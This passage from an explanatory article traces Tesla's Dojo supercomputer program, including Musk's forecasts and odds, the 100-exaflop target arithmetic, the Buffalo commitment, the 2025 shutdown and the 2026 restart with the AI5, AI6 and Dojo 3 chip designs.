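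Tesla designs the chip and Samsung makes it, just as TSMC made the Tesla-designed D1. Some early reports of the shutdown obscured this. NDTV's *Tesla Shuts Down Dojo Supercomputer Team* described the decision as upending Tesla's effort "to develop in-house chips for driverless technology", and Bellan wrote that it ended that effort. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort* (August 8, 2025) accurately refers to an in-house supercomputer instead. Musk had ended the separate line of training chips and moved Tesla's design effort to AI5 and AI6.

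That effort has since had problems too. Lambert reported in August 2026 that the Samsung manufacturing process intended for AI6 had low yields, meaning too many chips on each wafer were defective. Musk has also abandoned AI4.5, planned as the next chip for Tesla's cars, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*.

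## Elon Musk: his claims for Dojo and the restart of 2026

Musk announced Dojo himself and set many of its public deadlines. He first mentioned it in April 2019, at a Tesla investor event on self-driving cars. In August 2020 he called it "a beast" in a post to recruit engineers. Five days later he wrote that the first version was "about a year away" and that the chips, power and cooling were all hard problems.

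A year later, Tesla had one working tile on a laboratory bench. Production began in July 2023, almost three years after Musk's one-year estimate. The obstacle he had named was real, since Tesla was still testing the power and cooling equipment in 2022.

### The odds Musk gave

Musk was more cautious about whether Dojo would succeed than about its schedule. *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a ‘Dojo’* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that in October 2022 he said he wasn't sure Dojo would be better than off-the-shelf Nvidia chips. In July 2023 he told investors that Tesla would spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. On the same call he said Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware "as fast as Nvidia will deliver it to us".

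Musk spoke most plainly about Dojo in January 2024, when an analyst asked why Tesla's results did not mention it. He called Dojo "a long shot worth taking because the payoff is potentially very high", according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. He said that success was by no means certain and that Tesla was hedging with large orders from Nvidia. He also said that Dojo was already running training jobs and that Tesla planned versions 1.5, 2 and 3.

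Investors therefore had fair warning 19 months before the shutdown. Musk had expressed the same doubt in October 2022, before the first cluster was late and Venkataramanan left, so those setbacks weren't his only reason for lowering expectations.

In July 2024 he sounded more confident. 3DTested's *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster* (2024) reports that he promised to step up work on Dojo because Nvidia's GPUs were so expensive. A year earlier he had justified the project by saying the GPUs were scarce. He expected the D1 machines to match 8,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which he called "not massive, but not trivial either".

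### The 100-exaflop target

Tesla published its most ambitious computing target in a chart in June 2023. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla shares update and new details on Dojo supercomputer* describes a curve that started with Dojo production in July 2023, reached the world's top five supercomputers by early 2024 and hit 100 exaflops that October. If D1 chips had supplied all of this, Tesla would have needed:

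- 100,000,000 teraflops ÷ 362 teraflops per chip = about 276,000 D1 chips
- 276,000 ÷ 3,000 chips per ExaPOD = 92 ExaPODs

With the alternative figure of 376 teraflops per chip, the answer is about 266,000 chips, or 89 ExaPODs. Tesla had announced seven.

Analysts disagreed about whether the target covered only Dojo. Byrne thought it did, and wrote that Tesla expected to reach 13 exaflops in 2023 and 100 by the end of 2024. Frank Downing of ARK Invest, an investment firm, compared the target with the capacity of all the GPUs Tesla already had. Tesla Mag's *Dojo Will Secure Tesla’s Lead in Rolling Out Autonomous Taxi Platform* quotes his calculation that Tesla's computing capacity would have to grow more than twentyfold from the 4.6 exaflops its 14,000 A100s provided in 2022.

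Downing's reading fits the numbers better. In 2023, reaching 13 exaflops with Dojo alone would have taken 12 ExaPODs, and Tesla was still struggling to finish its first. Tesla's 14,000 A100s and the 10,000 H100s it switched on in August 2023 together had a peak of about 14 exaflops. So Tesla was probably counting all its training computers.

That made 100 exaflops a realistic goal. Tesla would have had about 96 exaflops in December 2024, with 84 from the 85,000 H100s it expected to have by then, about 4 from its A100s, and about 8 from the promised Dojo machines. But it appears to have fallen well short. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had the equivalent of 67,000 H100s in July 2025, or 66 exaflops, after enlarging Cortex by nearly a third. Before that expansion, the total would have been about 51,000 H100s, or 50 exaflops. If these figures cover only Cortex, the A100s would add only about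 4 exaflops.

Whether Tesla missed this target depends on the number format used. Byrne equated 100 exaflops with just over 25,000 H100s, which implies nearly 4,000 teraflops each. That matches Nvidia's rating for 8-bit numbers when the chip skips multiplications by zero. By this measure, the 35,000 H100s that Tesla was running in April 2024 had already passed the target. But Tesla's earlier totals for its A100s match the 16-bit ratings, so 16-bit is the fairer test.

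Tesla does not appear to have published the number of D1 chips it installed, so only its plans can be compared. In 16-bit arithmetic, they were:

| Date | Plan or forecast | Exaflops | Equivalent in D1 ExaPODs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Seven ExaPODs in Palo Alto | 7.6 | 7 |
| June 2023 | 100 exaflops by October 2024, probably including GPUs | 100 | 92 |
| January 2024 | A Buffalo system equal to 10,000 H100s | 9.9 | 9 |
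| July 2024 | D1 machines equal to 8,000 H100s by the end of the year | 7.9 | 7 |
| July 2025 | Dojo 2 equal to 100,000 H100s in 2026 | 98.9 | 91 |

The July 2024 forecast was about the size of the original Palo Alto plan, although Musk presented it as an increased commitment. Dojo 2 was supposed to be more than 12 times as large.

### The Buffalo plan

New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2024 that Tesla would spend $500 million on a Dojo supercomputer at its Buffalo factory. Automotive Dive reported that Tesla would install it over five years and that it was expected to be among the world's most powerful computing platforms.

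Musk corrected that impression the same day. In a post quoted by Drive Tesla Canada (2024), he confirmed that the machine would be a Dojo but wrote that $500 million was "only equivalent to a 10k H100 system from Nvidia". He added that Tesla would spend more than that on Nvidia hardware in 2024 alone.

The agreement behind the announcement was even looser. Tesla's *Letter of intent* to two New York development bodies proposed a computing cluster "including" Dojo in about 100,000 square feet of the factory, so Tesla could have spent some of the money on GPUs. Running and maintenance costs also counted toward the $500 million. Tesla was to spend $350 million by the end of 2025 and the rest by the end of 2029. The letter was not binding, and its proposed penalty for missing the spending targets was to double the rent, which was to start at $2 million a year.

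Tesla expected the cluster to start operating in the spring of 2024. On May 13, after layoffs at the company, Hope Knight, the head of the state's development agency, wrote to ask about "the status and future plans for the Dojo supercomputer in Buffalo", so Tesla had probably not told the agency that it was running. Tesla replied on May 29 that the factory remained essential to its future. There appear to be no reports of a Dojo cluster starting up in Buffalo, and Musk closed the program more than four months before the first spending deadline.

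### Morgan Stanley's $500 billion

In September 2023, Morgan Stanley estimated Dojo's value to Tesla at $500 billion, the figure in Ludlow and Gurman's headline. Its analysts assumed that faster training would bring robotaxis and software services to market sooner, and that these would earn far more than car sales. Musk had made a similar argument in July. "If we had more training compute, we'd get it done faster," he said of self-driving, and he said full autonomy might bring the largest jump in asset value in history.

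Even if that was right, the computing power Tesla needed did not have to come from Dojo. Musk's comparison for Buffalo works out to $50,000 per H100, so 100 exaflops of H100s would cost about $5 billion, or 1 percent of the value Morgan Stanley expected. If Dojo did the same work for a quarter of the money, as Tesla claimed in 2021, it would save less than $4 billion.

Dojo could have been worth more than this while Nvidia had too few GPUs to sell, because a delay to robotaxis might have cost Tesla more than the chips. But seven months after the estimate, Tesla had 35,000 Nvidia H100s running, and within two years it had closed Dojo. Any value Tesla gets from robotaxis in the next few years will come from networks trained largely on Nvidia's hardware.

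### The restart and AI5

Musk announced the restart on January 18, 2026, once he considered AI5 far enough along, and gave the new machine a different purpose, computing in space. According to *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), from the Russian hardware news site ServerNews, he had described AI5 as almost finished and AI6 as at an early stage, with AI7, AI8 and AI9 to follow.

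AI5 reached tape-out in April, which supports Musk's account of its progress in January. *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts its performance at 40 times that of AI4, the chip now in Tesla's cars. Musk got that figure by multiplying an eightfold increase in computing power by a fivefold gain from optimizing the design. Faisal's *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (2026) reports that Musk has also called AI5 about 12 times as powerful as AI4, while Tesla told investors it had about ten times the computing power.

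The smaller figures are more useful for comparing hardware. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) puts AI5 at 2,000 to 2,500 trillion operations a second, about the same as the H100, which Nvidia has been selling since 2022. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion for 8-bit work without skipping zeros.

Musk has also reduced AI5's memory. In October he set it at 72 gigabytes of LPDDR5, a low-power type common in phones, although Faisal still gave about 96 gigabytes in November. LPDDR saves energy but moves data more slowly than HBM, which matters in training. A similar choice reportedly ended the AI4.5 car chip. Tesla switched that chip to LPDDR5X and then found that it couldn't move data fast enough, according to *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the report by The Information. Tesla has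 not confirmed this, and no report suggests that AI5 has the same problem.

On November 22, Musk wrote of AI5, "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4." EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026) reports that he named Tesla's training clusters as the chip's other initial use. Tesla may therefore train networks on its own chips again before Dojo 3 exists.

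The announcement also weakens Musk's cost argument for closing Dojo in 2025. Without the cars, AI5 loses the largest market Tesla already has. The argument may still hold if Tesla sells Optimus in large numbers or puts AI6 in its cars.

### The design of Dojo 3

The only detailed account of Dojo 3 comes from slides that appeared in early November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, published on November 6, treated them as Tesla's own disclosure and credited the images to the company. 凤凰网 relayed that article two days later, but described the roadmap as leaked and one slide as "alleged". It also noted that the slide gave the wrong manufacturing process for AI4. It is unclear where or when Tesla first presented the slides.

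The slides are probably genuine but may be out of date. They show AI6 with nine times the memory of AI4, which is 144 gigabytes if AI4 has 16, as Tom's Hardware assumed. Musk had given the same figure for AI6 in October. On the same assumption, the slides show AI5 with 96 gigabytes, which was out of date if Musk's cut to 72 still stood.

The slides describe Dojo 3, or D3, as a processor made of several smaller dies, called chiplets, with stacked HBM. Some dies would sit side by side on a densely wired base, and others on top of each other. HBM would remove the memory limit of the SRAM-based D1, but Nvidia had used HBM all along, and DensityAI is adopting it too.

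Smaller dies are easier to manufacture because a single defect can ruin a die. In a simple model, the share of dies without defects is e^(−area × defect density). With one defect per ten square centimeters, 52 percent of dies the size of the D1 would have no defects, compared with 85 percent of dies a quarter that size. The D1 had six spare nodes, so it could survive some defects, but chiplets waste less silicon. However, signals have to cross between chiplets, and the packaging costs more.

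In space, radiation can also corrupt data in a chip's memory, and ServerNews expects at least some versions of D3 to have protection against it. Cooling is harder too, because there is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away, so a computer must radiate it. An ideal panel at 60°C radiates about 1,400 watts per square meter from its two sides. Even ignoring heat from the sun, a 15-kilowatt D1 tile would need about 11 square meters of panel, and an ExaPOD's 120 tiles would need nearly 1,300. A machine for orbit therefore has to do more computation per watt than one on the ground, where Tesla could use water cooling.

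The slides also cast doubt on Musk's 2025 plan to merge Dojo 3 and AI6 into one chip. According to 凤凰网, AI6 will combine several dies but probably not use HBM, so Tesla again appears to have separate designs for inference and training. D3 might reuse AI6's processor dies with different memory, which would preserve part of Musk's plan, but no available source reports this.

ServerNews notes that Tesla did not disclose D3's performance, memory capacity, manufacturing process or schedule. AI6 is not expected until 2029 or 2030, with an estimated 17,000 to 46,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, already on sale, reaches 35,000 trillion in 4-bit training and 17,500 trillion in 8-bit work. Unless D3 is much faster than AI6 or arrives much earlier, it will have to compete with GPUs at least one generation beyond Rubin. No further details of D3 appear to have emerged by early December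 2026.

### Who leads the work now

Musk is the only person publicly identified as having overall control of Tesla's chip program. He has said that he joined the AI5 team every weekend, which suggests he did more than approve budgets and schedules. The Information's *How Elon Musk Is Building the Terafab Team Inside Tesla* indicates that he is also assembling a team at Tesla for Terafab, his planned chip factory.

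No available source names a current head of chip design or of Dojo 3. Tesla may well have one it hasn't announced, since someone has to run the design work when Musk is away. Sun might have been a candidate before he left for DensityAI. The head could also be a manager from the unnamed AI hardware company that Tesla bought this year, though nothing published so far connects that company with Dojo 3.
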